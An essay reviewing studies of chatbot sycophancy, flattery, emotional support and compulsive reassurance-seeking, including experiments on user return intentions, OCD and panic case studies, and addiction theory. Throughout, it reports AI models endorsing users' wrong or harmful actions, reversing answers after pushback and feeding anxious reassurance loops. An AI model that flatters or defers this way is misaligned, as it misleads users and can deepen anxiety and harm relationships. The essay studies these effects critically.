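People respond to compliments from a machine even when they know the compliments mean nothing. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people do a cooperative task with a computer. According to a later Japanese study, *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果* (roughly, "The effects of computer messages on users' mood and choices"), the task was a guessing game in which each participant thought of an animal and the computer tried to name it by asking yes-or-no questions.

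One group received praise they believed was sincere, a second received flattery, and a third received generic feedback. The flattery group knew that the computer's compliments had nothing to do with how well they played, but still felt better than the generic feedback group, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of both the interaction and the computer. In these respects, flattery worked about as well as sincere praise.

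That result supports the premise that praise feels good and suggests that the pleasure does not depend on believing the praise. The experiment was small, with about 14 people in each group, and it measured what they reported rather than what they did afterwards.

The Japanese study measured behaviour. In one experiment, 72 people played a quiz against a computer that sometimes suggested their answer might be wrong. In another, 60 people played the animal game. The computer flattered some of them, criticised others and gave the rest neutral messages. At the end, it asked everyone to help update its database for as long as they were willing. Flattery made people calmer and more relaxed, but they did not rate the flattering computer very highly, accept more of its suggestions or put more work into its database. This is some evidence against the idea that feeling good makes people do more, but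 one request at the end of a laboratory session is a poor guide to how people would spend their free time over a month.

*Machine talk* (Chai, Li and Huang, 2026) reports five studies of compliments from shop staff and service robots. Customers were more receptive to flattery when it came from a robot, but they preferred genuine praise from a human. The results suggest that this is because people suspect a human flatterer of wanting something and credit a human who gives honest praise with kindness, but mostly assume that robots have neither motive.

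Drawing attention to the robot's thought processes led customers to perceive motives and to prefer praise over flattery. Giving it a more human appearance did not. Many chatbots now show users a version of their reasoning before they answer. If the same effect applies to them, users who can read the reasoning may be quicker to suspect the compliments. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a shop robot that compliments a customer's jacket is very different from a chatbot that knows a user's private thoughts.

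### How often chatbots take the user's side

The largest study of agreement is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). It compared the responses of 11 models with human judgments and found that, on average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

A preprint of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) lists four proprietary models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7) and seven open-weight ones: three from Meta's Llama family, two from Mistral, and one each from DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers tested them between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them.

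The models responded to three collections of text:

- **Requests for advice.** There were 3,027 open-ended questions about personal matters, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist. The human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The paper labels its results with differences from the human rate, so this probably means 48 percentage points, or endorsement in about 87% of cases.
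- **Disputes the user had lost.** These were 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the author in every one of them. The models sided with the author in 51%.
- **Harmful actions.** From 6,560 statements about things such as lying, irresponsibility and self-harm, the models endorsed 47%. One person was thinking of pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

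For the first and third collections, Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly endorsed the action or clearly did not. That left a median of 885 replies per model to the 3,027 requests for advice, and 1,432 to the 6,560 harmful statements. The percentages for these collections therefore describe only the minority of replies that took a clear side. Including the vaguer replies did not change the overall conclusion.

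In the preprint's test on Reddit disputes, the models had to answer only "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole). People do not normally use chatbots this way. And because readers had blamed the poster in every dispute, a model answering at random would also have sided with the poster about half the time. A test for favouritism would also need disputes where readers had sided with the poster. If a model wrongly cleared guilty posters much more often than it wrongly blamed innocent ones, that would point to a bias towards the user rather than poor judgment.

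Anthropic's figures come from ordinary use and are much lower. Sycophancy appeared in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, the highest rate. Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations but, on these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones.

Differences in method help explain the gap between 9% and 51%. Cheng and colleagues chose disputes in which the user was in the wrong. Anthropic did not select conversations this way, and in many of them the user's plan was presumably sensible, so agreeing with it was not sycophantic. Anthropic also tested newer models and used another version of Claude as the judge, which may have been lenient towards the company's own products. The company's figures imply that only about one in 185 conversations with Claude was both a request for guidance and sycophantic,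 but someone who talks to a chatbot every night about a troubled marriage will meet sycophancy far more often than that.

Users can also get a chatbot to agree by insisting. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back against Claude, and in 9% of those where the user did not. People pushed back most often in conversations about relationships (21%). In one case, someone asked whether their text messages sounded anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after the person objected. If agreement is rewarding, people may learn to keep arguing until the chatbot gives in, as well as to come back to it.

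### Whether agreement makes people want to return

Cheng and colleagues also ran the experiments that people most often cite as evidence that sycophancy keeps users coming back. The preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, and the published version added a third, for a total of 2,405.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either took their side or, in line with Reddit users' verdict, said they were in the wrong. In the second, the researchers gave 801 people the same kind of task but told some that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to support or to oppose them.

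| | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, human or AI label | Live chat about a real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

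People also preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% better and trusted it more. In both the first experiment and the live chat, they said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

The 13% figure compares average ratings. Participants rated their likelihood of returning on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 13% higher after agreement, or about 0.6 of a point in the live chat. They had no opportunity to return, so the figure doesn't show how many would have come back. People are poor at predicting their own habits, particularly a few minutes after being told they behaved well. A later trial of sycophantic AI is a better guide because it covered three weeks of actual use.

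The comparison is a more serious problem, because all the participants met either support or condemnation, and nobody talked to a chatbot that found some fault on both sides. The preprint quotes the instructions for the live chat, which told the agreeable chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In the experiments with imagined disputes, the disapproving replies were at least polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

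Let R be the average willingness to return after each kind of conversation. The difference that the experiment measured has two parts:

$$R_{\text{agree}} - R_{\text{condemn}} = (R_{\text{agree}} - R_{\text{balanced}}) + (R_{\text{balanced}} - R_{\text{condemn}})$$

The difference of 0.6 of a point combines the benefit of agreement with the effect of being condemned, and without a balanced chatbot for comparison, there is no way to tell how much each contributed. The Japanese experiments, which did include neutral messages, suggest that the effect of condemnation could be large. People liked the critical computer less than the neutral or flattering one, while flattery did little to raise their opinion.

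Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as quiet agreement. That is a fair reason to leave out replies that give no opinion, but it doesn't apply to replies that criticise both people, such as "your sister was rude, and you should still apologise for shouting", which people could hardly mistake for approval.

A further problem with the live chat is that the disapproving chatbot was no more honest than the approving one. The researchers deliberately asked people to recall ambiguous conflicts, then instructed the chatbot to condemn the user whatever the facts, so users may sensibly have trusted it less. For the imagined disputes, Reddit's readers had at least agreed that the poster was wrong, so the disapproving reply was arguably the honest one.

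The experiment's agreeable chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, so the experiment is good evidence about how current chatbots affect people's judgment. It is weaker evidence that people would gradually stop using a more honest chatbot, because no company would sell the chatbot used for comparison.

Agreement can rationally raise a user's trust in a chatbot without giving any pleasure, so even a clean effect on willingness to return would not prove that agreement acts as a pleasant reward. For example, a man might be 80% sure that he was right in a quarrel with his brother. He thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge that is right 90% of the time or a useless one that is right half the time. A good judge would then agree with him 74% of the time and a useless one 50%. If the chatbot agrees, he should raise the probability that it is a good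 judge from 50% to 60%. If it disagrees, he should lower it to 34%. He therefore has more reason to return to the chatbot if it agrees with him.

Participants' comments fit this explanation at least as well as one based on pleasure. They often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and according to the preprint, such comments were about equally common whichever chatbot people had used. Many seem to have thought they were getting an honest opinion. This matters for the theory of addiction because someone who values a chatbot's judgment, rather than craving its approval, might lose interest on discovering that it agrees with everybody.

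In the second experiment, people were more willing to return to an adviser that agreed with them, by nearly a point on the scale, whether they believed it was a human or an AI. They were also about 0.7 of a point more willing to return when they thought the same text had been written by a person rather than an AI. So a human who agreed with them would have been the most attractive adviser, although chatbots have the advantage of being available at any hour.

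Sycophancy might also increase use indirectly, by damaging relationships that a person would otherwise spend time on. If a chatbot persuades a woman that she owes her sister no apology, phoning her sister becomes less appealing, and talking to the chatbot becomes more appealing by comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that people said they were less willing to make up, but did not track what happened to the relationships.

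### When flattery puts people off

People's stated dislike of flattery is some evidence of how they will respond to a compliment, but not a reliable predictor. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that even blatantly manipulative compliments work remarkably well, although most people dislike compliments with an obvious ulterior motive and think they are good at spotting insincerity. Chatbot users have objected to excessive praise, and their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

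Flattery can make people like a computer more but believe it less. *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (Lee, 2010) describes an experiment in which participants found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but were more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when participants had to do a second task at the same time, which suggests that doubting a flatterer takes attention. People who talk to a chatbot while watching television or lying half asleep in bed may have little attention left for such doubt.

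This split between liking and trust makes it hard to tell how flattery affects use. Someone who wants help with a tax return has good reason to abandon a chatbot whose answers they no longer believe, but someone who wants company may not care, since a companion can be wrong about many things and still be pleasant. Excessive praise could therefore drive away people who come for information while keeping those who come for comfort, and an average over all users would hide both effects.

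Praise, warmth and agreement may also have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a neutral, machine-like style and others in the manner of a close friend. Agreement raised people's trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the style was friendly. In the preprint, the friendly style also weakened the effect of agreement on willingness to return, but that result did not hold up in the published analysis, which corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Perhaps agreement sounds more like flattery and less like a judgment when the chatbot writes like an eager friend.

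Differences between people may matter most, because the claim about addiction concerns a minority. If a compliment irritated nine users and captivated the tenth, it would look harmless on average. Cheng and colleagues found that age, gender, personality, and experience with AI did not significantly change how much agreement raised people's willingness to return. But their questionnaires did not cover how much a person craves praise, which seemed to matter in Fujiwara's experiment.

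## Empathy and reassurance

The chatbot that praised the woman's email also sympathised with her and calmed her fear of looking lazy. Empathy and reassurance may reward her in different ways. Most people enjoy being understood even when nothing is wrong, but reassurance is worth little to someone who isn't worried. The fear it relieves can return within minutes, though, and then the same reassurance is worth having again.

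### Feeling understood

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments relevant to the first reward, with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations in all. Cheng and colleagues had compared an agreeable chatbot only with one that condemned the user. Ibrahim and colleagues instead compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one that set out several points of view without taking a side. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, with different instructions. Language models tend to validate users by default, so the researchers added a second step that removed any validating or affirming language from the neutral replies.

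The sycophantic chatbot agreed with people more than the neutral one, but it probably also sympathised with them more, so the experiments can't separate the effects of agreement and empathy.

In the first experiment, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice about. Some rated how important it would be to get each of four kinds of support from someone close to them, and the rest rated how important it would be to get them from an AI chatbot. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated how much of each kind of support it gave them.

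| Kind of support | Wanted more from someone close than from AI (d) | Supplied more by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04, no clear difference | 0.07, no clear difference |

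The numbers are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. At 0.8, which psychologists call large, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group about 71% of the time. At 0.2, which they call small, this would happen about 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

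People therefore looked to friends and family mainly for understanding and encouragement, the two things the sycophantic chatbot provided most. It gave no more useful information than the neutral chatbot did. However, the second experiment had no human advisers, so it does not show that the chatbot was as comforting as a friend.

In the third experiment, 592 people each named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how the same conversation would go with that person. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. Feeling that one has talked enough could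 mean that the conversation helped, but it also removes a reason to phone a friend.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

In the fourth experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics they chose from a list of 16. The researchers wrote the topics around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical approval could do some harm.

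Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and how inclined they were to take it to close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, users of the sycophantic chatbot preferred friends and family by 0.37 points less than users of the neutral one did (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to consult it as to consult friends and family.

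To find out why, the researchers used mediation analysis, which here meant, roughly, estimating how much of the 0.37-point difference would remain between people who felt equally understood by their chatbots. About 0.15 points would remain, so feeling understood accounted for 0.22 points, or 59% of the difference. In similar calculations, finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48% and being in a better mood for 34%. Feeling more certain of one's opinions did not explain the effect.

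These percentages add up to more than 100 because the explanations overlap. Someone who feels understood is also likely to call the conversation helpful. The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random but could not assign them to feel understood, so people who liked their chatbot for some other reason may have rated everything about it more highly. Feeling understood is still a good candidate for the reward, but confirming this would require an experiment that varies it separately from agreement.

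Participants felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went by, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. This counts against the idea that people soon get used to such warmth. The feeling also grew among the neutral chatbot's users, but more slowly. Mood after each session stayed level or fell slightly.

Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot (d = 0.20). They did not spend less time with other people, feel significantly less understood by others in general, or differ in emotional well-being. The 0.19-point difference is equivalent to 19 in every hundred people rating their satisfaction one point lower while everyone else answered as before. Because the comparison is between two chatbots, it does not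 by itself show whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

Comparison with the chatbot may explain the result. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not explain the difference in satisfaction on its own, so people may have become less satisfied with their friends because the chatbot seemed nearly as understanding. But a bad week with friends could also have led people to rate those friends as less understanding and their social lives as less satisfying, in which case the comparison explains less than the analysis suggests.

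Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of another possible explanation, that the chatbot turned people against their friends by taking sides in quarrels. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did after one conversation about a conflict.

In the fifth experiment, 500 people had a brief conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot tended to call its advice objective.

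The closest the experiments come to showing that feeling understood brings people back is a choice participants made after three messages to each chatbot. In the three-week trial, people were paid for their time and received a bonus for completing every session, so we can't tell from their attendance whether they would have returned unpaid. The effects were also no larger in people with weaker social networks. If warm chatbots were addictive mainly for lonely people, one would expect at least a slightly larger effect in that group, although the trial measured preferences rather than loss of control.

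### How reassurance keeps a worry going

Reassurance is the second reward. An anxious person asks a question and feels relieved by the answer, then starts to doubt it, becomes anxious again and asks again. Asking is negatively reinforced, meaning that the person keeps doing it because it relieves the anxiety.

Clinicians know this pattern best from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and health anxiety. People with OCD have distressing, unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and try to relieve the distress with repeated acts (compulsions), which can include asking for reassurance. People with health anxiety persistently fear that they are seriously ill.

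In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) interviewed ten patients with each condition, all of whom sought reassurance excessively. Eight in each group sought it daily. Both groups consistently said the benefit was short-lived. One patient with health anxiety would feel relieved at the doctor's, then leave the consulting room, think of something else to ask and decide another appointment was needed.

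All ten patients with OCD said that reassurance usually made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. This is a problem for the theory, because reassurance that brings no relief should not reinforce the habit of asking for it. However, everyone in the study said they became more fearful when they could not get reassurance. Asking might therefore be rewarding because it prevents this increase in fear, even when it doesn't make the person feel better than before.

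Relief may not last because reassurance, as Haciomeroglu (2020) explains in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, stops people from finding out that what they fear would not have happened even without it. For example, a man who phones his wife every morning to check that she locked the door never discovers that the house would have been fine without the call. He may even credit the call with keeping it safe. Among the study's 53 patients with OCD, those with more severe symptoms paid closer attention when seeking reassurance. The patients completed the questionnaires at only one point in time, so the study cannot show whether the symptoms or the habit came first.

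Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2023) point out in *Therapists’ beliefs about excessive reassurance seeking and helping manage it* that people with depression and with other anxiety disorders also seek reassurance excessively. People with depression often want to know whether others still care about them. Reassurance seeking differs between disorders, so findings about OCD may not apply to everyone who asks a chatbot for comfort.

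### One evening of questions

Suppose at eight in the evening the manager answers the woman's request for leave with "Thanks, let's talk tomorrow." She had hoped for a yes. The table shows what happens over the next few hours, with invented ratings of her anxiety from 0 to 10.

| Time | Anxiety before | What she asks the chatbot | Anxiety after | The doubt that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | 7 | What does "let's talk tomorrow" mean? | 3 | The chatbot has never met the manager |
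| 8.25 | 6 | Do these earlier messages from the manager sound annoyed? | 3 | She didn't mention that she left early twice last month |
| 8.50 | 6 | Does leaving early twice change the answer? | 4 | The reply included the word "probably" |
| 9.20 | 7 | What are the chances that the manager is angry, as a percentage? | 4 | The chatbot may just be trying to be nice |
| 10.00 | 7 | Are you only saying that to make me feel better? | 4 | It would say no either way |

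When she puts her phone away at eleven, her anxiety is back at 6. The chatbot's five replies lowered it by a total of 15 points, and her doubts raised it by 14. She is only one point calmer than at eight o'clock, but she has had five rewards, each within seconds of asking a question.

In the learning rule, the reward for asking is the drop in anxiety that follows, which averaged 3 points. The rule leaves out what happens half an hour later, so her learned value of asking can keep rising on evenings when asking does her almost no good overall. She also doesn't have to enjoy the conversation for this loop to continue. She might find it tedious and still reach for her phone the next time a message worries her.

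The next morning, the manager asks which week she wants. If she had left the phone alone, she would have learned that a vague message can be harmless and that she can get through an evening without knowing the answer. Instead, she may conclude that the chatbot was right and that she could not have coped without it.

Each of her chatbot's answers was reasonable by itself, and none was sycophantic, since a manager who wants to talk usually isn't angry. The problem is the repetition, which is difficult to detect in a single reply.

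### Chatbots as a source of reassurance

Friends and relatives limit how much reassurance a person can get in an evening. They get tired, go to bed or point out that they have already answered. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) argues that such limits are useful. The argument is based on exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, in which patients face what they fear and refrain from the compulsion that normally relieves the fear. They have to remain uncertain long enough to discover that the feared thing doesn't happen.

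In their view, a source of reassurance interferes more with this learning if it answers quickly, sounds certain, addresses the person's exact fear, costs little and can be consulted any number of times. A chatbot can do all of this. If the person asks "Is the manager angry?", a sister can answer in general terms, but a chatbot can read every message the manager has sent and rephrase its answer until it fits the doubt.

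People do use chatbots in this way. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with OCD and found that 31 described compulsions involving AI. These consisted of seeking reassurance, confessing, and asking the chatbot to make decisions. One person suspected that friends thought the OCD had improved, because the questions now went to ChatGPT instead. Another explained that ChatGPT gets into specifics in a way that a web search doesn't, and added, "It feels like an addiction." (Barkhuff reworded all the posts to protect people's privacy.)

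Some posters disagreed, and one said that AI reassurance always helped to end a spiral of obsessive thoughts. The 31 posts came from a search for AI on an OCD forum, and one researcher categorised all of them, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is among people with OCD, let alone among chatbot users in general.

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a 2026 study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, found that some repeatedly asked chatbots whether their symptoms could mean a serious illness. One described asking, while anxious, what swollen lymph nodes feel like and whether they could be cancer. Others used chatbots to calm themselves when they were panicking or brooding.

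*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) gives the most detailed clinical account. The patient, whom Armstrong calls Hailey, was in her mid-20s and had generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She began using ChatGPT in 2024, when her boss suggested it for emails to customers. Two years later she was asking it how her messages sounded, then revising them and asking, "How about now?" She also asked whether a new partner was losing interest and whether she would get into graduate school.

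Hailey's use rose and fell with her worries. During a breakup or while waiting for a university's decision, she consulted ChatGPT several times a day, but in calmer periods she could go for days without it. This pattern suggests that she was seeking reassurance more than the pleasure of a friendly conversation. She also struggled to stop asking for predictions about her applications even though the predictions made her more distressed, like the health-anxious patients who kept asking without feeling better.

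Knowing about sycophancy did not protect her. She told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers, then asked, "Are you just saying that?" The instruction had given her something new to doubt. According to *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders*, many who seek reassurance from other people also doubt that it is genuine and therefore ask for more.

As Armstrong acknowledges, Hailey's case cannot show that ChatGPT caused any of this. Hailey had often sought reassurance from other people before she used ChatGPT, and she sometimes used it for ordinary help with writing.

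### Three years of panic and ChatGPT

*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) provides a longer record. Its first author, who has panic disorder (recurrent attacks of sudden, intense fear), studied his own use of ChatGPT over three years. He had kept 87 conversations about panic and related health worries, and used these and other records to reconstruct 43 episodes of symptoms. ChatGPT played a part in 31 of them.

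In one episode he felt dizzy, measured his blood pressure at 150/90 and asked whether he was in danger. ChatGPT told him the reading alone did not indicate an emergency. He measured again, got nearly 160 and asked whether a blood vessel might burst. After half an hour he reported that the reading was "finally" 125/79, then admitted he had taken more than 30 measurements in that time.

By then ChatGPT had changed its approach. It pointed out that he was using the monitor to feel safe and told him to stop measuring. Of the 792 replies he analysed, 97 mainly tried to interrupt his checking, while 114 mainly offered reassurance. A poster in Barkhuff's study also said that ChatGPT had refused to answer any more requests for reassurance.

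It is less clear how well the interruptions worked. The records of the blood pressure episode do not show whether he stopped. On another occasion, ChatGPT told him he could stop worrying about his blood pressure if his readings stayed within a certain range for two or three days. He asked whether it was stable now. ChatGPT said it was and gave him another set of criteria, so its attempt to end the checking became part of the checking.

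These accounts show that some anxious people ask chatbots the questions they used to ask relatives and doctors, that the answers can bring relief, and that the worry can return. The belief that this makes an anxiety problem worse still comes from clinical work on human reassurance. Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning on which exposure treatment depends. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* (2026) similarly reports no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria, in which searching online for symptoms increases a person's fear of illness.

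No one has established that a chatbot is worse than the alternatives. In Pan and colleagues' study, Pan himself felt less trapped in a cycle of worrying and searching with ChatGPT than he had with search engines. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions in an evening might otherwise have asked a partner the same questions, or spent the time reading about rare diseases.

### When support helps

There is a good case that empathy and explanation from chatbots do more good than harm for many people. In another episode, numb hands and feet made the same man fear a stroke. ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause numbness on both sides of the body, and he was calmer when similar sensations came back later. Over three years, he called friends and family less often during attacks, took their advice when things were worse, and had fewer full panic attacks. He was also receiving medication and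 counselling, so ChatGPT may have contributed little to the improvement. It also sometimes did harm, for instance by suggesting an unsafe breathing technique and by listing drug reactions that gave him new fears.

Trials offer firmer evidence. Pan and colleagues cite a preliminary trial of 41 patients with panic disorder. Panic severity fell significantly over four weeks among those who used a chatbot but not among those who received a book about the disorder. The chatbot followed a cognitive behavioural therapy script instead of generating its own replies. In a larger four-week trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot built for treatment, users' symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more than those of people on a waiting list.

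Both chatbots delivered a planned treatment, and neither trial separated the effect of a sympathetic manner from that of the therapeutic exercises. The trials show that a supportive chatbot can help people with the problems that might make them vulnerable to repeated reassurance, but they don't show that an ordinary chatbot will have the same effect on someone who consults it late at night about a lump.

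### Warmth without deference

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that critics of sycophancy who treat a kind manner as part of the problem, as some do, are confusing receptiveness with deference. Receptiveness means showing a willingness to engage thoughtfully with another person's view, even one the speaker rejects, while deference means changing one's judgment to suit the other person. If someone shows a friend a bad poem, the friend could be receptive without being deferential by saying "I can see why you like it, but I think it has serious flaws", whereas "I like it too" would be deferential even if said coldly.

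Common measures of sycophancy do not separate a gentle tone from agreement well. Isley and colleagues took replies that people had written to Reddit posters who were in the wrong, and had a language model make them more receptive without changing the verdict. The model kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but the new versions scored much higher on a measure of social sycophancy that includes validation and indirectness. A chatbot that gently tells people they are wrong could therefore be rated sycophantic even when its judgment is good.

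The researchers then asked 200 people to compare original replies with their more receptive versions. All the replies were critical of the person asking. When a human had written the original, people rated the receptive version 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale and strongly preferred its author as someone to consult about their own problems. This held even when they agreed that the person asking was in the wrong. When an AI model had written the original, the improvement was only 0.13 points, probably because the models' replies were already quite receptive.

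This helps with a question that the five experiments on feeling understood left open, because the replies here gave the same verdict and differed only in manner. A sympathetic manner attracts people even without agreement. However, the participants were judging replies to strangers, and they stated a preference rather than returning for more advice.

Isley and colleagues also tested whether developers can add warmth without adding deference. They gave a model each dispute twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account in the third person. Let a be the share of disputes in which the model blamed the user less when it read the user's own version, and b the share in which it blamed the user more. Their deference score can then be written as

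$$S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

A score of 0.5 means that users gain no advantage on balance by telling the story themselves, and a higher score means that the model takes their side more often. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 0.47. Telling it to be more receptive raised its score to 0.56, which means that the share of cases in which hearing the user's side made it more lenient was 12 percentage points larger than the share in which it became harsher. The same instruction raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 0.49 to 0.54.

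A two-step method avoided most of this. The model first wrote its reply as usual and then used a tool to make the wording more receptive while keeping the original judgment. Both models became much more receptive, but their deference scores stayed close to where they had started, at 0.48 and 0.50. Developers can therefore make a chatbot kind and still have it tell people they are wrong, at least in disputes of this type.

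That is good for the quality of advice, but it only partly answers the worry about compulsive use. If people enjoy feeling understood, they will still find it rewarding to talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them kindly. And an independent judgment may not help someone who seeks reassurance compulsively. Even if the woman's chatbot had assessed her manager's message honestly every time she asked, she would still have gone back to ask it again.

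### Reassurance and support

Having the chatbot refuse to give reassurance might not solve the problem, because the user could turn to another chatbot. The patients whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed in 2017 reacted badly when other people withheld reassurance. Those with OCD described anger and a sense of abandonment, and most patients said they kept asking or found someone else.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis instead distinguish reassurance from support. A person seeking reassurance wants to be certain that nothing bad will happen, while a person seeking support wants help coping with the distress. Patients with OCD who had sought support said that they did so infrequently and not compulsively, and that it brought them closer to other people. Seven of the ten patients with health anxiety could not think of a time when they had sought support. In their later paper, Halldorsson and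 Salkovskis suggest helping patients shift from seeking reassurance to seeking support, and cite research in which support from other people was effective and acceptable to both patients and carers.

This suggests that empathy from chatbots might be part of the remedy for repeated reassurance. When the woman asks at half past eight whether her manager sounds annoyed, the chatbot could say that waiting until tomorrow sounds hard, but that another guess about the manager's mood is unlikely to settle the question. It could also suggest finding something else to do for the evening. She would still feel understood without getting another prediction to doubt.

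Zaboski and colleagues propose distinguishing helpful use from reassurance seeking by asking how the person knew when to stop. Someone drafting an email can stop when it is finished, but someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right, and for an anxious person that feeling may not last the day.

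## Wanting more while liking it less

Armstrong's patient kept asking ChatGPT for predictions about her university applications even though the predictions distressed her. Fear of not knowing may have been enough to keep her asking, but addiction researchers have another explanation for this kind of behaviour. They argue that the urge to seek something and the pleasure of getting it come from partly different brain processes, so the urge can grow while the pleasure stays the same or fades. If this happened with chatbots, a user could get bored of a chatbot's compliments and still find it harder to stay away.

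### How liking and wanting come apart

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the theory they proposed in 1993. In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and colleagues tested this in rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as babies do. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in their striatum never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Yet when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as usual. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without seeming to enjoy it more.

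Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, but patients rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about rewards. Some treatments for the disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. Some patients also crave L-dopa, another Parkinson's medicine, without liking it any more than other patients do.

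Robinson and Berridge add the idea of sensitisation to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more and more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. The change can last for years, so the sight of a syringe can set off an intense urge in someone who gave up the drug long ago and no longer expects to enjoy it much.

People can want something in this sense without being aware of it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both doses were worthless, but pressed the cocaine button more often. In an extreme case, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, while rats encountered a rod that gave them mild electric shocks. The rats kept returning to touch the rod and even climbed over a barrier to reach it.

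The theory requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking, so pleasure doesn't have to decline. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study in which people who developed an alcohol problem wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

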